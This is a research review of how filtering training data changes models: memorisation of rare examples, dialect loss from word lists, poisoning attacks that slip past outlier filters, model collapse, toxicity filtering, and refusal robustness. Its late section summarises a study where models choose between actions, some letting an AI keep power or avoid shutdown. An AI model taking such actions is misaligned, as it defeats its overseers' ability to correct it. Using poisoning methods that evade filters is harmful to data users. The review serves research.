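Memorising a rare example can help a model even when its label might be wrong. If a mislabelled photo shows a common kind of bird, the model can learn the right label from other photos of that kind, and memorising the wrong one can do harm. If a photo is the only one of its kind, the model has nothing to compare it with, and fitting it helps as long as the given label is more likely to be right than any other. An error detector can therefore work well on common material while doing little better than guessing on rare material. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, warns that memorising errors may hurt a model when many labels are wrong. It also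 says it is unclear how far a related proof about one-off examples applies to more typical datasets.

### What happens when researchers remove the memorised examples

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes, giving each network a random 70% of the data. For each image, they estimated memorisation by comparing the networks trained on it with those that were not, because measuring it directly, by retraining without each example in turn, would have taken millions of training runs. They did the same with 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a larger photo collection. The images with the highest memorisation scores were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled ones, as the theory predicts.

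About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is modest, but it goes against the intuition behind many filters, because the images that helped more included most of the obvious oddities and errors.

The researchers then looked for pairs in which one memorised training image raised accuracy on one test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. On CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 such pairs, involving 888 test images. Of those test images, 774 depended this strongly on only one training image. They removed the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, and compared the results over 100 runs.

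| CIFAR-100 test images | Accuracy with all training data | Accuracy without the influential images |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 76.06% | 73.52% |
| The 888 in the pairs | 72.14% | 45.38% |

The 888 images account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. Someone who looked only at the overall score would see a small decline and miss that the model had become much worse at a few kinds of image.

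An ordinary filter would probably do less damage per image removed, because Feldman and Zhang chose these images for their effect on those same test images. Some of the benefit comes from how people assembled the dataset, since the most influential pairs, fewer than a fifth of the total, were almost always near-duplicates or photos from the same series. The effect also depends on how varied the data are. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with many similar examples of each, yielded only 35 pairs.

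Being rare in a dataset is also different from belonging to a minority group. Feldman notes that the kinds of example in the theory need not match any category a person would name. A photo can be rare because of its lighting, and a minority group can be well represented in a dataset. The experiment is good evidence that deleting unusual examples harms accuracy on similar ones, but it applies to a social group only to the extent that the group's examples are few and unlike the rest.

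### Outlier removal as a security defence

Duddu and colleagues collected research on how removing outliers to defend against poisoned data affects other risks. They report that it makes poisoning less effective, as intended, and also protects against inputs that an attacker has slightly altered to fool a finished model. But the evidence for the second effect concerns screening inputs before they reach the model, so we can infer little from it about filtering training data.

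When a developer removes the memorised outliers and retrains, the new model memorises other records instead. This makes it easier for attackers to infer sensitive details in those records. It also makes it easier to find out whether the records were in the training data, which is part of what researchers call the privacy onion effect.

According to the survey by Duddu and colleagues, outlier removal also increases discrimination, because detectors flag too many members of minorities as outliers, and the number flagged grows with the dataset. The only support for this is Shekhar and colleagues' *FairOD* (2021). As Duddu and colleagues describe it, that paper's finding is about which records a detector flags, not whether a model trained on the remaining records treats the minority worse. They found no research on how outlier removal affects the reconstruction of training records, though they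 expect it to make reconstruction easier.

Duddu and colleagues suggest that all these effects arise because defences change how much a model overfits or memorises, which attacks then exploit. They present this as a conjecture about correlations, and the case for it is weak for outlier removal. They look for a factor linked to both a defence and a risk, and predict that the risk will grow if both links point in the same direction. For outlier removal they list only one factor, the length of the data's tail. A longer tail makes outliers easier to detect and also goes with more discrimination, so they predict that removing outliers increases discrimination. But removing outliers shortens the tail, which by the same logic could just as well reduce discrimination.

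In slides about their survey, Duddu and colleagues list outlier removal among the defences with too few known factors. Feldman's theory gives a more direct reason to expect harm. If a filter deletes a group's few examples, the model has none left to learn from.

### Word lists and the language they remove

Text filters can remove minority material without measuring rarity. A word-list filter flags certain words wherever they appear, and some groups use those words more often or differently. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied this in C4, a collection of English web pages used to train language models such as T5. One of C4's filters deleted every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words. The list was originally made to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions, and it includes "sex" as well as slurs.

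The word list removed about 30 million of 395 million pages. These made up 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, probably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. The researchers estimated each page's dialect with a statistical model built from 60 million tweets and US census data on the places the tweets came from. The list removed 42% of the pages classified as African American English and 32% of those classified as Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those classified as White-aligned English.

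Despite these large differences, the word list was not the main reason that African American English is scarce in C4. The dialect makes up 0.07% of the final collection, and the removal rates imply that it made up only about 0.11% before the list was applied. Other causes, such as who writes web pages and what the earlier filters discarded, must explain most of the shortage. The dialect estimates are also less reliable for web pages than for the tweets used to train the dialect model. Some words may also count twice, since a reclaimed slur could both lead the dialect model to label a page as African American English and cause the list to remove that page.

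To see what the deleted pages were about, the researchers also sorted a random sample of 100,000 into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual, while others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Of the identity terms they searched for, those for sexual orientations were the most likely to appear on deleted pages. In a sample of 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", 22% of the pages with "lesbian" and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Most pages in this sample were therefore the kind the filter was meant to remove, but it also deleted pages about topics such as same-sex marriage. This leaves fewer ordinary discussions of gay and lesbian people for a model to learn from.

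### Seven filters compared on the same web pages

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, began by reading 55 technical reports on English language models, to find out how developers remove harmful text from pretraining data. They sorted the methods into eight types:

- using only trusted sources, such as Wikipedia and books
- collecting pages by a rule, such as links that Reddit users had upvoted
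- keeping pages that resemble high-quality text
- classifying text as toxic or harmless
- applying word lists or similar rules
- blocking certain websites
- involving people in choosing sources or examples
- following an internal safety policy

Stranisci and Hardmeier found no description of such a filter for ten models or model families, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3. Most developers do not release the code needed to reproduce their filtering. Few have tried to keep their filters from reducing the presence of minorities in the data. The exception Stranisci and Hardmeier name is the developers of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset, who checked their toxicity classifier on different dialects of English.

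They then ran seven filters on pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They took five samples from August 2024, each with about 103,000 English pages. To identify the gender and origin of the people mentioned, they used software to find people's names and match them to a database of 10.8 million individuals. They divided origin into Western and post-colonial, counting members of some minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans, as post-colonial. An average sample contained 128,025 mentions, of which 21.5% referred to women.

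Two of the filters were word lists, one used for C4 and one made up of hate-speech terms from the HateBase database. Three were toxicity classifiers that developers have used on real training data. The last two were quality filters, trained to distinguish 50,000 good documents from 50,000 random web pages. One filter's good documents came from Wikipedia, and the other's came from OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

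| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 2.3 | 1.6 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| HateBase word list | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| fastText classifier | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| profanity-check classifier | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| Quality, Wikipedia | 15.1 | 17.2 | 12.7 | 11.2 |
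| Quality, OpenWebText | 44.6 | 42.6 | 33.1 | 33.4 |

Every word list and toxicity classifier had its highest removal rate for a group of women. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that these filters systematically increase the under-representation of women. The effect of gender is fairly consistent, although the HateBase list removed more mentions of post-colonial men than of Western women. Origin (Western or post-colonial) has no such consistent effect.

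Applying the selection formula from the previous section shows that the C4 word list lowers women's share of all mentions only slightly, from 21.5% to 21.2%. The classifiers change it even less because they remove less than 1% of any group. The quality filters remove far more text and raise women's share, to 22.1% with Wikipedia as the example of good writing and 24.7% with OpenWebText.

Such small averages can hide large losses in particular kinds of text, as with the pictures of women on beaches. The researchers looked up the occupations of the people in the sentences that the word lists and classifiers flagged. For men, the most common occupations were much the same as in the full samples. For Western women, the most common was "pornographic actor", which was not in the top five in the full samples. For post-colonial women, "model" entered the top five. Much of the difference between men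 and women may therefore come from text about sex and appearance, some of which a developer may want to remove. Word lists also match harmless phrases, such as "married to", which was one of the five HateBase terms that matched most often.

The amount of harmful text the filters removed is harder to determine, because the study counts a sentence as harmful if one of the word lists or classifiers flagged it, and these filters often disagree. The fastText classifier flagged 2,649 sentences, profanity-check 2,155 and Perspective 459. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that fastText did. Without human judgments of the same sentences, nobody can tell whether Perspective missed most of the harmful ones or the other two wrongly flagged many harmless ones.

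Both quality filters increased the share of flagged sentences in the text. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences but about 90% of the flagged ones. The OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences but 69.3% of the flagged ones, which raised their share by about a quarter. A developer who relied on the OpenWebText filter to make data safer would have removed nearly half the text and left a higher concentration of flagged sentences.

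The study covers only people whose names the software could match to a Wikipedia page, and they are mostly Western men. It also misses texts that refer to a group without naming anyone, where Dodge and colleagues found some of the largest differences.

### From filtered text to trained models

The studies of text filtering so far describe datasets rather than the models trained on them. Dodge and colleagues wrote that models trained on filtered text will perform poorly on text from and about minorities, but they didn't train any models to test this. Stranisci and Hardmeier leave the behaviour of trained models to future work.

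The closest evidence about trained models comes from *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021). Xu and colleagues used automatic measures and human judges to test techniques for making language models' output less toxic. The techniques made the models worse at continuing text in African American English and text that mentions minority groups. Xu and colleagues traced this to the datasets from which the techniques learn what counts as toxic. Toxicity in those datasets is correlated with certain dialects and identity terms, so a technique can learn to avoid the dialect or the term. A toxicity classifier trained on similar data could make the same mistake when used as a filter. But detoxification can work in ways other than removing training examples, so these results don't measure the effect of filtering.

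C4 still contains about 250,000 pages that the dialect model assigns to African American English, down from about 440,000 before filtering with the word list. A model could learn a good deal about the dialect from that many pages, so the long-tail argument, which fits cases like losing the only photo of a penguin, doesn't settle the matter either. The filter is more likely to harm the model's understanding of particular uses of the dialect. None of the remaining pages contain the listed words, so the model would have few chances to learn how speakers use a reclaimed slur among friends, and might treat it as an insult.

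Dodge and colleagues published C4 both with and without the word-list filter, so researchers could test whether the filter makes a model worse at African American English. They could train one model on each version and a third on the unfiltered version after randomly deleting 21% of its text. If the word list causes the harm, the model trained on the filtered version should predict new text in African American English worse than the random-deletion model does, and the gap should be wider than for other English. Scoring text with and without the listed words separately would show whether the model is worse at the dialect in general or only at some of its vocabulary.

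## When a filter is fitted to the data it is meant to clean

Many filters estimate what normal data look like from the same dataset they clean. A distance filter calculates an average from good and bad examples together, and a loss filter first trains a model on all of them. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) calls outlier removal brittle for this reason.

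Suppose seven good examples have the values −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a filter keeps everything within 4 of the average. One bad example at 6 moves the average from 0 to 0.75 and lies 5.25 away from it, so the filter removes it and keeps all the good ones. But four bad examples at 6 move the average to about 2.2. They are then only about 3.8 away, so the filter keeps all four and removes the good examples at −3 and −2. The average of the remaining examples is about 3.2, so running the filter again also removes the good example at −1.

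If bad examples make up a share s of a class and all lie at distance d from the average of the good ones, they move the class average by s × d. The four bad examples make up 36% of the data, so they move the average by 36% of that distance. If they made up 3%, they would move it by only 3% of the distance.

### What a guarantee has to assume

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* measured how much harm a contaminated average can do. Its aim was a guarantee, meaning a limit on a model's loss that holds whatever examples an attacker adds. Suppose the attacker adds a share ε as many examples as there are good ones, and the filter's rule is fixed in advance. For any parameters θ, the added examples that pass the filter can raise the total loss by at most ε times the loss on the worst example the filter would accept:

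U(θ) = average loss on the good data + ε × worst loss on any accepted example

Training minimizes total loss, so the trained model's total loss is at most U(θ) for every θ. The researchers searched for the θ that minimizes U, which gives the tightest limit.

The guarantee assumes that the dataset is large enough for the loss on training data to be close to the loss on new data, and that removing outliers from the good data makes little difference to the model. The second assumption leaves out the kind of harm that Feldman and Zhang measured when they removed memorised images, so the guarantee limits the damage from bad examples the filter misses but not from good ones it removes. The calculation also needs a clean dataset, so it is a tool for comparing filters in advance. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) notes that the 2017 limits apply to linear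 models, and develops guarantees that also cover backdoors.

The researchers tested filters on two image tasks, telling handwritten 1s from 7s and dogs from fish. They first gave the filter the true class averages, which a real developer wouldn't know. Even when they added poisoned examples equal to 30% of the number of good ones, no attack they tried pushed the error rate above 4%, and they could guarantee that no attack would push it above 7% for the digits or 10% for the animals. When the filter calculated the averages from the contaminated data instead, the same amount of poison raised the error rate from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on the animals. With at most 5% added, the researchers could still guarantee that both tasks were safe.

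A filter can also be too loose even when it compares examples with the true averages. On IMDB film reviews, which the model had to sort into positive and negative, 3% poisoned data raised the error rate from 12% to 23% despite such a filter. The data had almost 90,000 features, one for each word, and many of the words were irrelevant to the task, so an attacker had plenty of ways to do damage without straying far from the average.

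### Why 3% was enough

In 2018, Koh and colleagues attacked five common filters, each fitted to the contaminated data and set to remove 5% of every class. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on Enron, a spam-detection email dataset, and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB reviews. The 2022 journal version gives the same figures. Older attacks, designed without filters in mind, failed against the same filters.

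Fitting filters to contaminated data explains only part of the attacks' success. Filters based on nearest neighbours or training loss are sensitive to small groups, so bad examples that resemble one another can make one another look normal. But averages barely moved when 3% of the data was bad, and the attacks got past the average-based filters by staying within their limits. Koh and colleagues checked this by designing an attack using only the averages of the good data, and it worked almost as well.

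The damage came from poisoned examples that the filter missed, so these results are evidence about misses. They are also close to a worst case, because the attacker knew the good data, the test set and the training method. Even so, the error rate on the handwritten digits hardly changed. All the models were simple linear classifiers, so the percentages are a poor guide to the effect on a large language model. Koh and colleagues did not consider attackers who trick a filter into discarding especially useful examples, and noted that this omission favoured the defender.

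### When a defence discards legitimate data

Network security researchers had seen that reverse failure years earlier in systems that learned to recognise worms, which are programs that copy themselves from computer to computer. These systems compared suspicious traffic with ordinary traffic and produced a signature, a pattern of bytes for a network to block. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006), in *Paragraph*, showed that a worm's author could mislead such a system even if every training example had the right label, because the author controls what the worm's traffic contains. In their analysis, the signature system Polygraph could have stopped a worm after it infected 0.5% of vulnerable computers, but misleading the system let the worm reach 33% of them.

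That figure measures misses, but the same method can also cause false removals. If worm traffic includes enough features of ordinary traffic, any signature will either let worms through or block legitimate traffic. *Limits of Learning-based Signature* (2017), a set of slides on such systems, lists "allergy attacks", which cause a defence to block legitimate traffic, among the known techniques. The attack on SpamBayes by Nelson and colleagues had a similar result. A developer who used the attacked program to choose emails for training would have lost more than a third of the good ones.

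In *Casting out Demons*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008) tried to clean training data for anomaly detectors without a trusted standard. These detectors learn what a server's normal traffic looks like and raise an alarm about anything else, so if the training traffic contains an attack, the detector learns to accept it. The researchers assumed that any one attack would occupy only a short stretch of time, so they divided 300 hours of traffic into three-hour slices and trained a small model on each. They then ran all the models on every packet (a small unit of network data) in another 100 hours of traffic, removed the packets that too many models classified as abnormal, and trained the final detector on the rest.

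On three real servers, a detector called Anagram caught none of the attack packets when it trained on the raw traffic, and all of them when it trained on the filtered traffic. It also raised more false alarms after filtering. On one server they rose from 0.01% to 0.34% of packets, or from roughly 70 to 2,200 in 100 hours. Some of this increase probably happened because the filter also removed rare but harmless traffic, such as the random parts of web cookies. However, the experiments included no comparison with random deletion, and a second detector, Payl, raised far fewer false alarms on one server after filtering.

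The researchers then violated their own assumption by putting one attack into every time slice and into the data for the final detector. Most of the small models classified the attack as normal, and the share of attack packets detected fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%, depending on the server.

Their remedy was to let the servers share what each had found abnormal. In the simplest version, a server deleted from its model of normal traffic every byte pattern that another server had classed as abnormal. Detection returned to 100%, but traffic that is abnormal on one server can be legitimate on another. On a mailing-list server, this deleted about 15% of the model's patterns and raised the false alarm rate from 0.25% to 0.48%. A more careful version rechecked whole packets and rebuilt the model from those that passed. It deleted only 0.4% of the patterns, lowered the false alarm rate to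 0.10% and kept detection at 100%, but took more than 11 minutes instead of 17 seconds. Cretu and colleagues pointed out that a malicious partner could exploit the simple version to make others discard legitimate patterns, though they did not test this.

### What happens when filtering is repeated

A filter's standard can also drift without an attacker. Developers often train models on text or images that other models generated, usually after filtering them. Suppose some property of a model's output, such as sentence length, follows a normal distribution, and a filter removes the outermost 5%. The cut-off is then a = 1.96 standard deviations from the average. With φ(a) for the height of the standard normal curve at that point, the standard deviation of the remaining output is

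√(1 − 2aφ(a)/0.95) ≈ 0.87

times what it was, so the spread falls by about 13%. If the next model learns a normal distribution with this smaller spread, and the filter again removes the outermost 5% of its output, the spread falls by another 13%. The table compares this with a filter that keeps the cut-off from the first round.

| Rounds of filtering and training | Spread, cut-off refitted each round | Spread, cut-off fixed |
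|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 87% | 87% |
| 2 | 76% | 80% |
| 3 | 66% | 76% |
| 4 | 58% | 73% |
| 5 | 50% | 71% |

A fixed cut-off removes less each round, because fewer outputs are extreme enough. A filter refitted each round always removes another 5%, however ordinary the outputs have become.

This is a calculation, and none of the studies discussed here tested that exact filter. Models' output also becomes less varied when they are trained repeatedly on unfiltered model output, which researchers call model collapse. *No Model Required* (2026) cites work by Shumailov and colleagues showing that rare outputs gradually disappear. Researchers therefore need to compare repeated filtering with an unfiltered run before attributing a loss of variety to the filter.

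*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses filters that select what people like. Many image generators offer four versions of a picture, and the one a user picks may end up in the next training set. If people choose from a very large number of versions, each round of selection and retraining multiplies the frequency of an output by a factor that grows with its appeal. Suppose half of the first model's images are bright, and bright images have twice the factor of dark ones. Bright images then make up two thirds of the output after one round and 97% after five.

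Ferbach and colleagues proved that if models reproduce their training data perfectly and train only on selected output, the output's average appeal rises towards the maximum and differences in appeal vanish. Outputs tied for the highest appeal keep their original proportions relative to one another, so some variety can remain. Mixing real data into every round limits the drift. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), an image generator that trained repeatedly on selected output produced more and more images of aeroplanes, the class the simulated users preferred. When an attacker corrupted the selection, adding a limited amount of real data did not undo the damage.

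### Filters that check for correctness

Other filters test outputs against something outside the model, such as a known answer. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) had language models answer each training question 50 times, kept only the correct answers, fine-tuned the models on them and repeated the process. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, LLaMA-2-7B's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 53.9%. Across the models and tasks, gains levelled off after four or five rounds. Meanwhile, the models produced less varied solutions and did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

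The filter had the answer key, so it cannot have reduced variety by mistaking correct final answers for wrong ones. A model gives its usual solution most often, so that solution also dominates the correct answers it trains on next. But repeated training on unfiltered answers might have reduced variety too. *Mind the Gap* (2024) also found that models that judged their own answers stopped improving after about four rounds. Their variety, measured by how often at least one of several attempts was correct, declined.

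Filtering can nevertheless be much better than using everything. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, trained a small network on 200,000 examples of a matrix calculation and used its answers to train a new one. With 10 million unfiltered answers, the new network did worse than the first. With a filter that kept only answers within 1% of the correct values, it was nearly twice as accurate as without one. Their theory, for simple classifiers with unlimited data, gives a condition for success. If the first model gets a share p of the answers wrong, and the filter keeps a share k_c of the correct answers and k_w of the wrong ones, training succeeds when

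(1 − p)k_c > p × k_w

or, in words, when correct answers outnumber wrong ones in the kept set. Even with 80% wrong answers, a filter that keeps 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones is good enough, because it leaves 18 correct answers for every 16 wrong ones.

That experiment covered a single round, but filtering can help over many rounds. In *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025), language models improved over several rounds of training only on selected solutions they had generated themselves, even though the dataset stayed the same size. *Stabilizing Self-Consuming Diffusion Models with Latent Space Filtering* (2025) reports better and more stable image quality after removing unrealistic images.

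Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, started with an image generator trained on 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of training on its own output, filtered by an outside checker, it produced digits about as clear as those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the checker, its output deteriorated badly and lost much of its variety. But they also proved that, in linear regression, the model eventually converges to the checker's own estimate, including any error in it. A stricter checker changes only how fast this happens, so early gains can stall or reverse if the checker is biased.

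A filter can also select directly for variety. The filter in *No Model Required* keeps texts with varied phrasing. It reduced collapse in repeated fine-tuning without needing a second model or human-written text for comparison.

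## What models fail to learn when harmful material is withheld

Developers want a model to recognise abuse and fraud as well as avoid producing them, but even a filter that removes only harmful material can make the model worse at recognising them. Suppose a collection contains 100 emails that ask the reader to "verify your account", 90 of them fraudulent and 10 from real banks. If a filter removes 88 of the fraudulent emails, 10 of the remaining 12 are genuine, and a model trained on them will treat the phrase as a sign of an ordinary bank notice. When the model later sees a fraudulent email with that phrase, it relies on the most similar text it has seen and mistakes the email for a genuine one.

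A model also has to recognize harmful requests to refuse them while still answering harmless ones. Training can tie refusal to harmful requests only if the model's internal state differs between the two. Developers can also steer a finished model by adjusting its internal activity, but only if they can find the part that corresponds to abuse. If pretraining leaves no clear representation of abuse, fine-tuning has to build one from far fewer examples.

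### Recognising toxic language

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tested how toxicity filters affect language models with 1.5 billion parameters. They scored documents with Perspective, a classifier that rates text from 0 to 1 for insults, threats, profanity and attacks on identity groups, and removed those that scored above a threshold. They tried five thresholds, from 0.95, which removes only the most toxic documents, to 0.3. They also built an inverse filter, which removes the *least* toxic documents.

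Longpre and colleagues found that the models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output but were also the worst at identifying toxic text. Models trained with the inverse filter, which removed the least toxic text, were the best at identifying toxic text on every test dataset. The researchers had fine-tuned every model on labelled examples of offensive language before this test, so those examples did not fully make up for what was missing from pretraining.

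The study did not include random deletion, but another experiment in it suggests that the amount of text removed isn't the main cause. Removing all the books from the Pile, a large public text collection, lowered identification scores by 1.3%, and removing OpenWeb, a varied set of web pages, lowered them by 1.5%. Each made up about 7% of the collection. Removing biomedical papers, which made up about 15%, lowered the scores by only 0.2%. Books and web pages contain the most toxic text, and removing them also reduced the models' toxic output, by 6.2% and 5.2%.

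Toxicity filters also lowered scores on question answering unrelated to toxicity. The table shows the average change across question sets for models trained on C4.

| Documents removed from C4 | Text kept | Change in question answering |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
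| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Least toxic | 92% | +1.7% |
| Lowest quality | 73% | +1.2% |

Longpre and colleagues note that these losses may simply reflect having less data. Yet the quality filter removed more text than the toxicity filter at 0.5 and raised the score. More likely, the toxicity filter removed good writing. Highly toxic documents in C4 were about 2.5 times as long as average and scored higher for quality than documents with little toxicity. Novels, for instance, are well edited but contain profanity and sex. The decline in question answering is therefore weak evidence that models need toxic text as such. Better evidence comes from the decline in identifying toxicity, since toxic text would teach that skill.

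### Steering a model away from toxicity

A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in a language model's internal representations, also called activations, so that activations further along the direction mean more toxic text. Models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, measured how separately a model represents concept i by its entanglement:

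E_i = the largest value of |v_i · v_j| over all other concepts j

Here v_i is the direction of concept i, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept's direction is perpendicular to every other concept's, and 1 means that it lies on the same line as another concept's. If toxicity and informal speech overlap by 0.9, moving the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.9 units away from informal speech, and the model begins to sound stiff. With an overlap of 0.3, the same adjustment moves them only a third as far from informal speech.

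Li and colleagues first trained tiny networks to represent twelve patterns in four dimensions. With so few dimensions, the largest overlap between patterns cannot be below 0.43. When four of the patterns were rare in the training data, the networks entangled them more than the others. As the researchers added examples of these four, their entanglement fell towards that of the rest, about 0.8.

They then trained Olmo-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with a lot of abuse. The share of 4chan posts ranged from 0% to 25% in steps of five points, with two training runs at each level. To measure how clearly a model represented toxicity, they fitted a linear classifier to the activations of each of its 384 attention heads (small processing units) to predict whether people had judged a text toxic. Average accuracy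 was only about one percentage point higher in the model with 25% 4chan posts than in the model with none, but more of its heads reached high accuracy, and the steering method adjusts only 30 heads.

Steering shifts the activations of those heads away from toxicity while the model writes. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on 10% 4chan posts, on prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about 13 demographic groups. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100. The number in brackets is the prediction loss on ordinary web text, which rises when a treatment damages the model's general ability.

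| Treatment after pretraining | C4 only | 10% 4chan posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Instruction to avoid toxicity | 32.1 (2.62) | 29.1 (2.62) |
| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Medium steering | 28.3 (2.72) | 8.2 (2.85) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 (2.68) | 37.6 (2.71) |
| Fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 (2.71) | 27.5 (2.73) |

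Without any treatment, the 4chan posts made the model more toxic. Every treatment then made it less toxic than the C4 model. Weak steering on the 4chan model produced less toxic text than strong steering on the C4 model, and it reduced general ability much less. With more than 10% 4chan posts, toxicity after steering rose again, though it stayed below the C4 model's.

The advantage was smaller on a second set of prompts, Real Toxicity Prompts. Medium steering brought the 4chan model's toxicity to 14.3 with a loss of 2.85, and strong steering brought the C4 model's to 13.3 with a loss of 2.88, so the two performed about equally well. Li and colleagues also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful requests with the C4 model and 38.5% with the 4chan model, a difference of 15 requests that could be due to chance.

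The experiment adds toxic text to clean text, so it doesn't test a filter directly. Because the amount of C4 stayed fixed, the models trained with 4chan posts also had more training text in total, and no model received the same amount of extra harmless text for comparison. More text alone is unlikely to explain the result, though, since it would not have made the untreated model more toxic. The finding applies only to models that are treated in some way after pretraining. If a model is released straight after pretraining, filtering out toxic text does make it less toxic, as intended.

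### Refusing harmful requests

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues examined refusal in models with 1.7 billion parameters. They scored web documents for harm from 0 to 5, then trained one model on the raw text and another only on documents that scored 0. They next trained both models on conversations that included refusals, and finally on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. This last step simulates a customer adapting a model for an innocent purpose, which often weakens its refusals.

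At the end of this process, the model trained only on the safest text complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for the model trained on raw text. Maini and colleagues suggest that the model trained on the safest text had not learned how to respond to unsafe patterns because its training data contained none.

Adding material worked better than removing it. Rewriting mildly harmful documents in an educational style and including them lowered the rate to 33.6%. Adding dialogues in which an assistant refuses requests based on the most harmful documents lowered it to 25.1%, and adding texts that explain why such requests are wrong lowered it to 20.0%.

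These later gains are weak evidence about whether exposure to harm is useful in itself, because the added texts pair the harmful topic with the right response. The comparison between 38.8% and 43.8% is more direct, but the researchers didn't train a model on an equally large random sample, so the difference may arise because the safest documents were fewer or less varied. They also report this comparison only after the mathematics training. Before that step, a model trained on raw text refused almost every harmful request, as did one trained on the full safety mixture. The result therefore concerns how well refusals survive further training, and it doesn't establish that a model trained on safe text can't learn to refuse.

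O'Brien and colleagues later attacked some of the same models. Filtering did not consistently make the models harder to fine-tune back into harmful behaviour, and they remained vulnerable to attacks that put examples of harmful answers in the prompt.

### Text about misbehaving AI

Training data for language models also includes news, research and science fiction about AI systems, and much of this text describes machines that deceive people or seize power. A model acting as "an AI assistant" may draw on these descriptions. *Alignment Pretraining* tests this idea with models of 6.9 billion parameters. The researchers wrote 4,174 questions, each with a situation and two possible actions. One of the actions is misaligned but would help an AI system keep its power or avoid being shut down.

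One model was trained on ordinary data, and another on data with most text about AI removed. Two more were trained on the ordinary data plus about 1% artificial documents. One model's documents described AI systems that misbehave, and the other's described systems that face the same temptations and behave well. The documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the test questions. The other 1,503 tested whether the effect extended to situations the documents did not cover. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

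| Pretraining data | Situations in the added documents | New situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped here. The second row is no higher than the first, so a lack of examples does not always make a model worse at avoiding bad behaviour. Filtering also had little effect on general performance. After identical fine-tuning, the filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven general tests, against 0.49 for the unfiltered one, although it scored 0.28 rather than 0.33 on a test of handling individual letters.

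Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. The added documents often describe an AI system that considers the misaligned action and rejects it. The filtered model had read almost nothing about AI in such situations, and the researchers suspect that it did not know the reasons for choosing either action. A model trained with both the filter and the good examples did about as well as one trained with the good examples alone.

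Fine-tuning changed how the models ranked, much as in the 4chan experiment. After all four received the same training in helpful and safe conversation, the model trained earlier on text about misbehaving AI chose misaligned actions less often than the model trained on ordinary data. The researchers suggest that early exposure may have made the behaviour easier for later training to target. The model trained on good examples still did best. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data.

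Guessing between two options gives 50%, so the 45% and 51% in the table are both close to chance. The first model only slightly preferred the aligned action, and extra stories about misbehaving AI removed that preference without creating one for misbehaviour. The questions also measure which action a small model picks from a list, and nobody knows how well this predicts what a capable model does during a long task. Each model was trained only once.

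### Removing dangerous knowledge

The evidence in favour of filtering is strongest for technical facts. O'Brien and colleagues used two filters to keep models from learning about biological weapons. The stricter one removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the documents in the later midtraining stage. They replaced the removed text so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on the same amount.

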